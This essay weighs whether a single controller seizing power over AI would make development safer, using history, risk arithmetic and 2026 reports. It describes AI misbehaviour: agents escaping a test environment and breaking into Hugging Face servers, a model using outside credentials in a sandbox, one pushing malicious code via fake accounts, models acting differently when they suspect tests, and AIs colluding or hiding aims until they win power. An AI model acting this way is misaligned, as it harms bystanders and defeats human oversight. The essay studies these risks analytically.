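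People who worry about centralised AI projects sometimes compare them to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which wise characters refuse because of what its power might do to them. On this view, power corrupts mainly by freeing people from the social pressures that keep most of us considerate, since someone who depends on nobody can ignore objections. Such power also attracts people who want it for its own sake, and those who start with good intentions may come to justify terrible acts as "safer." A centralised project might still be the best way to maintain high safety standards, but the ruler's initial good intentions would be poor evidence that the project would maintain them.

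Research on war supports part of this. Earlier studies found that revolutions tend to bring aggressive leaders to power. *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (Colgan and Weeks, 2014) shows that revolutions also often produce personalist dictatorships, which lack strong institutions to restrain those leaders. Revolutions that end this way are significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those that produce other kinds of government, because they combine a leader who tolerates risk with weak restraints on that leader.

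Former rebels have shown a similar tendency with nuclear weapons. Arms Control Wonk (2015) lists Mao Zedong, Saddam Hussein, Muammar Gaddafi and Charles de Gaulle among the leaders who sought them after careers as rebels. It attributes this partly to former rebels' greater tolerance for risk and partly to the value they place on independence. The list alone does not show how many former rebels had no interest in nuclear weapons.

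Institutions can restrain dictators as well as elected leaders. Weeks (2012) argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* that regime insiders in some dictatorships hold the leader accountable for decisions about war. Civilian insiders tend to be more sceptical of force than military officers. In a magazine interview, Weeks says that other top people in these regimes may oust a leader who starts a war and loses it, so leaders try to avoid wars that are hard to win.

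In a roundtable that ISSF, a forum on international security, published on Weeks's later book, Goemans objected that the theory focuses on one government at a time instead of on how governments react to each other, and offered a different explanation for the Falklands War. Downes thought the theory paid too little attention to differences in how dictatorships control their armies. Also, a dictator can hope to keep power after a war goes badly, but not after an AI takeover, so someone reckless about war might still be careful about AI.

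If Weeks is right, though, sharing power with insiders who could remove the ruler would provide some restraint, but it could also create the factions that cause time pressure. A sole ruler would avoid that pressure, but nobody could stop the ruler from taking a reckless gamble.

### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

The United States once had a dangerous technology to itself. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. American scientists hurried early in this period and later slowed down.

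The Manhattan Project began as a race with Germany. According to The New York Review of Books, President Roosevelt gave the bomb top priority because he wrongly feared what Hitler was trying to do. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the work at Los Alamos so that Hitler could not use such a weapon unopposed. In *Rotblat Account*, he says this reason disappeared when it emerged that the Germans had abandoned their programme. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from the Nuclear Museum, describes him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

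Rotblat asked why others stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. In Rotblat's view, these scientists were a minority, and most were content to let someone else decide what to do with the bomb.

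At a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. CERN Courier describes Los Alamos racing to assemble the atomic bombs even though Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources to build its own.

This shows that a project can continue after the race that started it has ended. It is an imperfect test of what a secure ruler would do, because the United States was still at war. Controllers who took power to stop a dangerous rival could find other reasons to continue, and the researchers who remained might want to see the work succeed.

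### The American monopoly

American work on nuclear weapons slowed sharply once the war was over. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter of a dissertation on American nuclear weapons, describes scientists leaving Los Alamos as fast as they could. In mid-1946 the country had nine cores for implosion bombs, the type it had dropped on Nagasaki. It had 13 a year later and 50 in 1948, though another count puts the total at 50 by the end of 1947. The laboratory's theoretical division completed one of its main machine calculations in 1946 and two in 1947. A staff shortage delayed a series of tests by a year.

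The armed forces were not pressing for more. In October 1945 an Air Force board concluded that the bomb did not yet justify major changes to the service. According to *Making Light of the Light Elements*, another chapter of the dissertation, military leaders and the responsible congressional committee had little reason to complain about the speed of weapons development before 1949.

The Soviet test forced scientists and policymakers to reconsider how fast and how intensively they were working. Discussion soon turned to the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that scientists had considered since the war. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that President Truman apparently first heard of the weapon in October 1949.

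On 31 January 1950, Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue working on the hydrogen bomb. Four days earlier, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed in writing to spying for the Soviet Union (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Six weeks after that order, Truman ordered an all-out programme, and the Fuchs case definitely influenced this second decision.

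The sequence suggests that having no rival had allowed a slower pace, but it isn't proof, because the scientists also faced technical obstacles. They lacked the computing power to tell whether their design would work, and they badly underestimated how much tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, it would need. Neither problem had much to do with the Soviet Union, but the United States decided to spend far more on solving them only after the Soviet test.

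American restraint might have delayed the hydrogen bomb but not prevented it. An Oxford University Press article argues that the Soviet Union would eventually have built one, and that this would have set off an American crash programme. The *New York Review of Books* article finds no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated. If so, the case fits the idea that lasting restraint requires control over every potential rival.

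The nuclear record supports the claim that competition affects how fast AI is developed, and that removing competition can ease some of the pressure to hurry. It also suggests that an imaginary competitor can have the same effect as a real one. Roosevelt raced against a German bomb programme that was less of a threat than he feared. A controller with no real rivals might likewise suspect a secret project in a remote data centre and hurry to stay ahead of it.

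The comparison is also weaker because an AI controller would have more reasons to continue than American leaders had in 1946. Those leaders had a monopoly on the bomb but had not seized power, and they could leave office without fearing for their lives. A government with enough bombs to destroy its enemies gains little from more, but stronger AI could keep producing wealth and medicine, including treatments that might cure the controller's own illnesses or extend their life.

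Much of the post-war slowdown happened because scientists went home, laboratory staff lost their sense of purpose and reactors wore out, not because anyone had decided to spend several years making nuclear weapons safer. A controller whose AI systems did most of the research would not lose most of its workforce this way, so development would slow down only if the controller ordered it to and kept to that decision.

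## Whether a sole controller would do better alignment work

Extra time lowers the risk only if researchers use it to find problems in their systems and the people in charge act on the findings. A sole project would have some advantages in this work, but it would lose many of the people who now find mistakes that a developer has missed or would rather hide.

### Advantages of a single project

Competing companies keep much of their research secret, so several teams may spend months on the same failed idea. A controller could bring their researchers together and give alignment most of the computing power, since it would have no product to launch. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research.

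A single project could also apply the same safety standard everywhere. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might lawfully run all AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. Such a project could set one list of dangerous abilities and require everyone to pause if an AI showed any of them. Companies have their own lists, but competition weakens those lists. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. Some developers may not want safeguards at all. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

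Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, technical teams would have to show that a model was safe before and after its main training, before staff used it internally, and before it gained access to further systems or data. A board of experts would have to approve each step by a supermajority. Any staff member could stop a training run at once, though a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses to be necessary, because nobody yet knows how to make a full case that a much more advanced model is safe.

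A single project might also lower the risk by training fewer frontier models. If each new model carried a 2% chance of disaster, independent of the others, five companies that each trained five models would together face about a 40% chance of at least one disaster. One project that trained five would face about a 10% chance, but if it trained 25, its risk would be the same as that of the five companies.

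A regulator could also enforce one standard and limit the number of gambles, without anyone seizing power.

### One system or many

If only one project builds AI, a single mistake can affect every model. The project might overlook a way its training rewards deception, train every later model the same way, and then rely on those models to run the army, the economy and its own safety research. With several developers, the same mistake might affect only one of them, and the others' systems could help contain the damage.

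Several developers also get more chances to learn. In 2015 almost nobody foresaw today's language models, and much of the alignment research from then doesn't obviously apply to them. Developers found methods that work reasonably well by trying them on earlier models. Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try is weaker if the first very powerful AI is one of many with similar power, because people can learn from its faults and build better AIs.

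Whether several systems are safer than one depends on whether the sound ones can contain the flawed ones. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. The table gives the chance of disaster under different assumptions.

| What it takes to cause a disaster | One system | Five systems with independent flaws | Five systems that share any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flawed system can do it | 10% | 41% | 10% |
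| Flawed systems must be in the majority | 10% | 0.9% | 10% |

If attack is much easier than defence, one flawed system is enough to cause a loss of control, so having five systems is about four times as risky as having one. If the sound systems can defend themselves and everyone else, having five carries less than a tenth of the risk of having one.

The last column is a problem for both sides. Developers use similar methods and data, hire one another's staff and copy one another's successes, so their systems may well have the same flaws. If so, a second system offers little protection, and a controller gains little by closing the other projects.

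Systems with different flaws could also collude. Several powerful AIs might gain more by dividing the world's resources among themselves than by fighting over them, and they wouldn't need to include people in the deal. Competition could increase the danger if systems that prioritize their own growth displace those that spend effort on helping people.

A controller could imitate some of this variety by having separate teams build systems in different ways. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each line of safety research its own team, because it isn't clear which will succeed. But one person would still decide which team's results to believe.

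### What outsiders find

Outsiders sometimes catch what a company's staff have missed. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found several new vulnerabilities when it stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring system in a pilot exercise. OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to protect against "self-confirmation."

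Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secret development would increase both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk that a few people gain too much power. If only a small group knows what the newest systems can do, only that group can look for faults in them, and the wider scientific community cannot warn the group if its safety plan won't work.

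Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful. The usual reason for that view is that publishing research helps less careful developers catch up. The same worry limits scrutiny today. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

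A controller with no rivals would not have this reason for secrecy, and could in principle let far more people examine its models than any company does now. This is one of the better arguments for a single controller. However, a controller who relied on AI to stay in power would have a new reason to hide the AI's faults. If researchers found a way to make the AI ignore orders, the public would need to know, but disclosing it would also help anyone planning a coup.

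Rivalry can also make companies accept more outside scrutiny. The "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes seems to have helped bring outside evaluators into OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Altman promised to admit them in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. A sole project would have no competitor to embarrass it by setting a better example.

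### Why bad news may not reach the ruler

The engineers who work on a model usually know the most about its faults, but they have to persuade their superiors, which is difficult in any organisation. Hastings-Woodhouse points to aviation, where junior crew members' silence has often contributed to accidents, and expects an AGI project's incentives to favour people who consider its systems safe. Under a ruler whom nobody can remove, engineers who speak up can risk much worse than losing a promotion.

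China's Great Leap Forward shows how badly this can go. In 1958 Mao Zedong set out to industrialise the country within a few years and moved the peasants into huge communes. Officials won praise for claiming record harvests and risked their careers or worse for reporting ordinary ones, so they exaggerated at every level. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the real harvest was about 200 million. It took grain from the villages as though the reports were true, and in 1959 it exported about four million tonnes while peasants starved. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million.

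In April 1959 Mao wrote to local leaders urging them to report honest figures. That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, described some of the Great Leap Forward's failures in a private letter to him. Mao circulated the letter, removed Peng from his post and began a purge of people with similar views. Officials went back to exaggerating their figures, and the famine grew worse.

Both the government's policies and false reports from officials contributed to the famine. The officials had good reason to fear answering honestly, and their reports help explain why the government kept taking grain from people who had none to spare.

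An engineer working for a sole controller of AI could face a similar choice. The controller might punish the engineer for delaying an important project over a suspected flaw if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. But an engineer who keeps quiet about a real flaw may never be punished, because the flaw might do no harm for years, and after an AI takeover there would be no controller left to punish anyone. The engineer would suffer from the takeover too, but may doubt that one more warning would prevent it.

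Suppose a warning about a dangerous flaw in an AI system has to pass through four levels of management, and each level passes it on 80% of the time. The warning reaches the ruler only 41% of the time. If the ruler starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of such a flaw and hears no warning, the chance is still about 13%. A ruler who wrongly believes that 95% of such warnings get through would put it at about 1%. This ruler could be willing to wait until AI was safe and still launch far too early.

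Better procedures can help with part of the problem. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the United States created a system in 1959 for sending urgent intelligence to the White House, and in its first year the average delivery time fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI project could use a similar system to deliver warnings about its models sooner, but this would not help if engineers were too afraid to send them.

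Missing grain also becomes obvious eventually, because people go hungry. A misaligned AI might give no such sign until it was too late, so a ruler who ignored early warnings might not get another.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Competition does not guarantee that companies will welcome dissent. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of an incident, disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had also asked METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

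ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' explanations of the firings. OpenAI said it fired the three researchers over a "breach of trust" after finding that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

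Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story to the press about models that are harder to monitor. They say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company, and that senior people supported this work. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

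OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company did not describe the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company needs to protect confidential information, but its staff may break a rule in good faith while the rules are still changing.

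The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed. An employee who is unsure may decide not to call an outside expert about a worrying result. This is a milder version of what happened to Chinese officials after Peng's fall.

Unlike Peng, the three could publish their side, speak to reporters and look for work at another developer. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI announced further work with METR, and Korbak was one of its critics on that occasion. A sole controller would leave no other frontier developer to hire them, and perhaps no independent newspaper to print their letter.

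### Whether a controller could invite scrutiny

A controller who understood all this might try to bring in critics. OpenAI's arrangement with its evaluators is an example of voluntary scrutiny. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

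*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. They will be able to read the models' unedited reasoning and will take no payment. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether they get further access, and can ask them to remove confidential material from their report. They cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though those models may matter most for loss of control.

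Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own controls. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. Under a further condition that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

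In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

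These evaluators have little formal power, but they can cause trouble for OpenAI if it treats them badly. Transluce will publish which requests the company refused. It can also take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its report uncut. Legislators can respond to what evaluators publish, and NPR reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic led to calls for new regulation. OpenAI also tells its employees that they have the right to report concerns to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office.

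A controller could copy all of these arrangements, but it would also command the board, the legislature and the agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a project's safety board binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. Even if the board kept the same members and rules after a seizure, the controller could replace it for voting against a training run, and its members would know this when they voted.

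In the earlier example, a warning about a dangerous flaw reached the ruler 41% of the time. Suppose an outside reviewer has an even chance of finding the flaw and always reports what it finds. The chance that the ruler hears about the flaw rises to 70%. If the reviewer fears dismissal and reports only half of what it finds, the chance is 56%, so fear removes about half the benefit. The real loss could be larger, because reviewers would probably be most afraid to report flaws that threatened the ruler's plans.

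A ruler could promise never to punish honest criticism, but Mao's request for honest figures did not protect Peng a few months later. Anonymity would help somewhat. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a representative would speak for an employee who raises a concern, because government staff have often been too afraid of retaliation to use such channels, even where the rules forbid retaliation. The ruler could also pay reviewers for each flaw they found, or let them publish their findings before the ruler had read them. These measures would work as long as the ruler kept to them. To make them reliable, the ruler would have to give somebody else the power to enforce them, and would then no longer have sole control.

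AI reviewers might not solve the problem, even though they have no careers to lose. Herd suggests that a ruler could learn the truth by asking a superintelligence, but this assumes that the superintelligence is honest, which is what the ruler needs to find out. A second AI could check the first, but if the same project had trained both, they might share a flaw or collude. The ruler could also retrain a reviewer that kept reporting unwelcome results, and might think of this as fixing a fault.

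## The risk created by the seizure itself

Seizing control is dangerous even if the controller would later slow AI development and listen to critics. The danger begins before the attempt, because planning to seize control changes how the planner and everyone else behave. It may also last for years if the attempt succeeds.

### Winning the race first

Someone who wants to use AI to end the race needs much better AI than anyone who might resist. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario with commentary, gives one company a large lead for this reason. If several developers had similarly capable AI, each would find it harder to act alone against the government and civil society.

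Seizing control of AI requires being first, so a would-be controller has more reason to hurry than a company that only wants to sell AI, which can do well in second place.

A seizure also cannot remove the risks people run before it happens. Suppose continued competition carries a 30% risk of losing control of AI, and 10 percentage points of this come before anyone has AI strong enough to end the race. A perfect seizure followed by perfect rule would cut the total to 10%. But if the plan makes the planners and their rivals hurry, raising the early risk to 15%, the total cannot fall below 15%.

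A developer with a long lead would have less need to hurry. It could also spend that lead on safety without overthrowing anyone.

### How the plan affects rivals and colleagues

Andrew Critch argues that a company does harm by intending to shut down other projects by force, even if it never tries. Staff change jobs and talk, so rivals learn of the plan. They expect that if they lose the race, they will lose their projects and perhaps be hurt, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure people nearby. This makes them more desperate to win and more willing to take risks. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this argument, because such a plan would increase enmity between teams, which in the model leads them to take fewer safety precautions.

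The plan would also damage trust. A company that sees every outsider as an opponent has trouble cooperating with other institutions, whose staff may include the people best able to check its work. Inside the company, a new employee who questions the plan may look like a potential traitor, so others keep their doubts to themselves. When the company has a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or prepare a defence. Critch expects this pressure to lead to rash acts.

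Critch accepts much of what defenders of seizure believe, including that AI could cause human extinction and that some careless project would probably build a deadly system if the world let every project continue. But Critch disagrees with them about who should stop such projects. Long before a developer could shut down its rivals, it would have AI with surprising abilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. Critch thinks humanity should have ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but doesn't want AI developers to prepare them.

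This relies on outsiders responding sensibly. A demonstration that alarms a government might lead it to regulate AI, or to start its own crash programme. A plan known to only two or three people might frighten nobody until they acted, but they would have few colleagues to point out their mistakes.

### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship" at OpenAI

OpenAI's early history offers a partial test of Critch's argument. In May 2015, when Google already owned DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first." Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the record of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI that December.

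The fear of DeepMind also made them hurry. In February 2016, Musk told his co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wanted OpenAI to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers. In another email that month, he called for urgency and a significant achievement within six to nine months.

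In 2017 OpenAI needed far more money for computing power, and its founders discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and to control it at first. In September, Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they shared his worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to them to choose a structure in which Musk could become a dictator when they could create one that avoided the possibility.

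OpenAI (2024) published the email while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had an interest in making him look power-hungry. But Internal Tech Emails carries the same passages in a copy marked as a court document. The emails OpenAI published also include Musk's statement a week earlier that his initial control would "change quickly" as the board grew, and that he would end up with about 25% of the influence. Brockman and Sutskever feared that he would keep absolute control as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended at the time. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough, and he left the board in 2018.

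The courts never settled what the founders had promised one another. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) recounts Musk's claim that Altman and Brockman promised a counterweight to the dominant AI companies, but only as an allegation. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Ruwitch's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders felt no single person should control AGI. Altman had a stake in the verdict when he testified, but the emails of 2015 to 2017 predate the lawsuit.

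They support Critch's central point. Fear that one developer would dominate helped create another and gave it a reason to hurry. Musk's suspicion of DeepMind's aims was enough to cause this, whether or not DeepMind planned to shut anyone down. A developer that did have such a plan could expect a stronger reaction.

Fear of a dictator was also a restraint, since it led two founders to refuse Musk the control he wanted. In early 2018, after Musk called for "immediate and dramatic action" to keep up with Google, Brockman answered that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

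### Whether anyone could trust the AI

Once the attempt begins, the AI needs enough ability and access to defeat governments and rival developers. It could use the same ability and access to take power for itself.

If the AI used in the seizure can be trusted with decisive power, its developers have already solved much of the alignment problem, because they know how to build a very powerful system that keeps doing what they intend even when hardly anyone could make it stop doing otherwise. Other developers could adopt the same methods, which would make continued competition less dangerous and reduce the benefit of a seizure. If the AI can't be trusted with that power, the seizure gives it to a system that may misuse it.

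A seizure might still have some value in the first case, because safe methods could be slow or expensive and careless rivals might refuse to use them. But before resorting to force, the would-be controller could offer the methods to everyone or ask governments to require them.

Whether an AI can be trusted also depends on who gives it orders. An AI that reliably obeyed the law would refuse to help with a coup, so the plotters would need a system without that restraint. Evidence that the public version is safe might not apply to theirs. They would have the greatest need for independent evidence about their system, but they could hardly ask outside evaluators to examine it.

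### Trusting the AI with a limited task

A defender of the seizure can reply that an AI might be reliable enough to help stop other projects but not to design a superintelligence. People can check some results of a limited task, such as whether a data centre is still running, but would find it much harder to check the aims of a new system more intelligent than they are. On this view, the controller would use a moderately trustworthy AI once, then spend years learning how to build a better one.

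This is the best answer to the dilemma, but how much it helps depends on how likely such a window is. The table gives made-up risks of losing control of AI in three cases. In the middle case, the attempt carries a 5% risk and the controller's later rule carries a 15% risk, for a combined risk of about 19%.

| What people can trust the AI to do | Risk if the race continues | Risk with a seizure |
|---|---|---|
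| Stop other projects and build superintelligence | 10% | 2% |
| Stop other projects only | 60% | 19% |
| Neither | 60% | 80% |

A seizure helps most in the middle case. It does harm in the last case, because competition leaves people some chance of noticing the AI's faults before it has decisive power. Suppose the first case has a 25% chance. If the middle case is impossible, the average risk is 47.5% with continued competition and 60.5% with a seizure. A seizure is safer only if the middle case has at least a 21% chance.

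The window exists only if an AI can stop every other project while still being too weak or too narrow to take over. Yudkowsky denies that this is possible. One reader who responded to Critch argued that weaker, less general AI is in general easier to align and test, and that developers should use the weakest system that can do the job. But a weak system probably could not stop every developer in the world against the wishes of their governments.

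An AI that is safe enough for a short operation to seize control may not be safe enough to enforce the ban afterwards. The ban would have to be kept in force and tightened as algorithms improve, so the AI would go on making important decisions for years. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, the risk of at least one such error is about 10% over 1,000 decisions and about 63% over 10,000.

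The controller would then need to be able to take the AI's powers away. They would also need to know beforehand that they were in the middle case and not the last one. A system that people can trust with a limited task and one that is hiding its aims might behave the same way until the task was over.

### A scenario that assumes alignment is solved

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a chief executive fears the government is about to push him aside, so he secretly makes his company's AI loyal to him. Each model passes this loyalty on to its successor. Other companies suspect something, but their audits find nothing, and the government merges their projects into his to keep ahead of China. He ends up ruling through the president, while people enjoy peace, prosperity and better medicine.

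The scenario assumes that developers solve alignment in time, so the most advanced AI systems have the aims their developers give them. It also assumes that checking an AI's aims is harder than instilling them, which is why nobody detects the plot. The AI Futures Project admits that these assumptions are in tension, since developers who cannot check an AI's aims will struggle to know whether they instilled the right ones. It says that holding both assumptions is fairly common in frontier AI companies. Safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic, and the group thinks the first assumption might well be false.

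Members of the group put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20% if there is no AI takeover. Someone who thinks an AI takeover has a 30% chance would multiply these figures by 0.7 to get an overall chance of 1.4% to 14%. The range would be higher if it included small groups as well as individuals. These figures are estimates of how likely such a dictatorship is, not of how safe it would be to attempt one.

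The scenario assumes that the AI stays loyal, so it isn't evidence that real AI would. It does illustrate how much the executive has to take on trust. His AI deceives auditors, officials and the public on his behalf, and he has to believe that it isn't deceiving him too. He also acts in haste, ordering the change in the AI's loyalties because he thinks his chance is about to disappear, and putting off the decision about whether to use it. Critch predicts this kind of rash decision, though this example is fictional.

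His success also does not end all competition. China still has its own, weaker superintelligence and negotiates with him over how to divide Earth and space.

The group thinks a chief executive is less likely to take over if alignment is so hard that solving it requires a government-led slowdown, because the government would then be watching the companies closely. If so, a seizure would be hardest to carry out when more time for safety research would be most valuable.

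### What tests of current models show

Tests in late 2026 give some evidence of how far people can trust existing AI. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its most capable models, released in November. When tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low.

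That is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but breaks the rules in 30% of situations it treats as real. It would break the rules in 3% of tests, about the same as the reported figure, but ten times as often in real use. Nothing shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but the test result alone can't rule it out.

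Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). The attack caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5. The researchers warn that such faulty justifications could make models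 harder to monitor. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

An AI helping to seize power would face events so unusual that it might mistake them for another test. A model that behaves well in tests might then keep behaving well, but one like Mythos 5 might harm people because it believed they were not real.

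Models newer than Mythos 5 have behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved the models, or they may be better at noticing evaluations. Anyone who wants to seize control needs to know which explanation is right, because only the first would mean the AI is safer to use.

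Models are also becoming more capable. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in one of Anthropic's tests, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. A model that tries to break out of a sandbox less often may still be more dangerous in the rare cases when it does.

None of these tests gives an AI a realistic chance of permanent power, so they cannot show what it would do with one. The results are encouraging for ordinary, supervised use, but they are poor evidence that an AI could now be safely used for a limited task in a seizure, because nobody would be able to correct its mistakes.

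### An obedient AI that is only waiting

A successful seizure would not prove that the AI was loyal, since an AI with hidden aims might have helped only because the seizure would remove everyone else who could stop it. The AI Futures Project points out that a chief executive who takes power with loyal AI looks "basically identical from the outside" to one whose AI is using him and will later turn on him.

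Suppose the controller initially sees a 20% chance that the AI has hidden aims, and thinks three-quarters of AIs with hidden aims would wait until after the seizure to act on them. If the seizure succeeds and the AI is still obedient, the controller's estimate should fall only to about 16%. But after watching the AI perform superbly in a crisis, the controller may trust it far more than that estimate justifies.

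If such a system expected a newer model to replace it, it would have reason to act before then or to pass its aims on to the new model. In the scenario, the company's AI does most of the work of building its successor, which is how loyalty to the chief executive survives, and hidden aims could survive the same way. But loyalty might fade. If each new model has a 95% chance of being as loyal as the last, the chance that loyalty survives four replacements is about 81%.

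A controller who paused development would avoid these replacements for a while. But the pause would not make the current system more trustworthy, and that system would be running the army and the police in the meantime.

### Fewer ways to recover

People can sometimes recover from losing control of an AI system if enough institutions can act independently. Suppose an AI escapes from a company in a world where power is still divided. Another company might notice the AI renting computing power and cut it off. A bank might freeze its money, or a foreign government might shut down the servers it was using. None of them would need permission from the company that lost control of the AI.

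After a seizure, one AI may run all these institutions for one ruler. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI turns against people, and that four independent institutions each have a 30% chance of stopping it in time. The chance that all four fail is about 24%, so the overall risk of permanently losing control is about 2.4%. If the ruler has absorbed three of the four, only one can still stop the AI, and the risk rises to 7%. In Stix and colleagues' terms, a loss of control that people could have contained is then more likely to become permanent.

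Divided power is not always safer, because competition produces more dangerous systems for these institutions to deal with. But a controller has to make the AI considerably safer just to make up for the lost chances of recovery.

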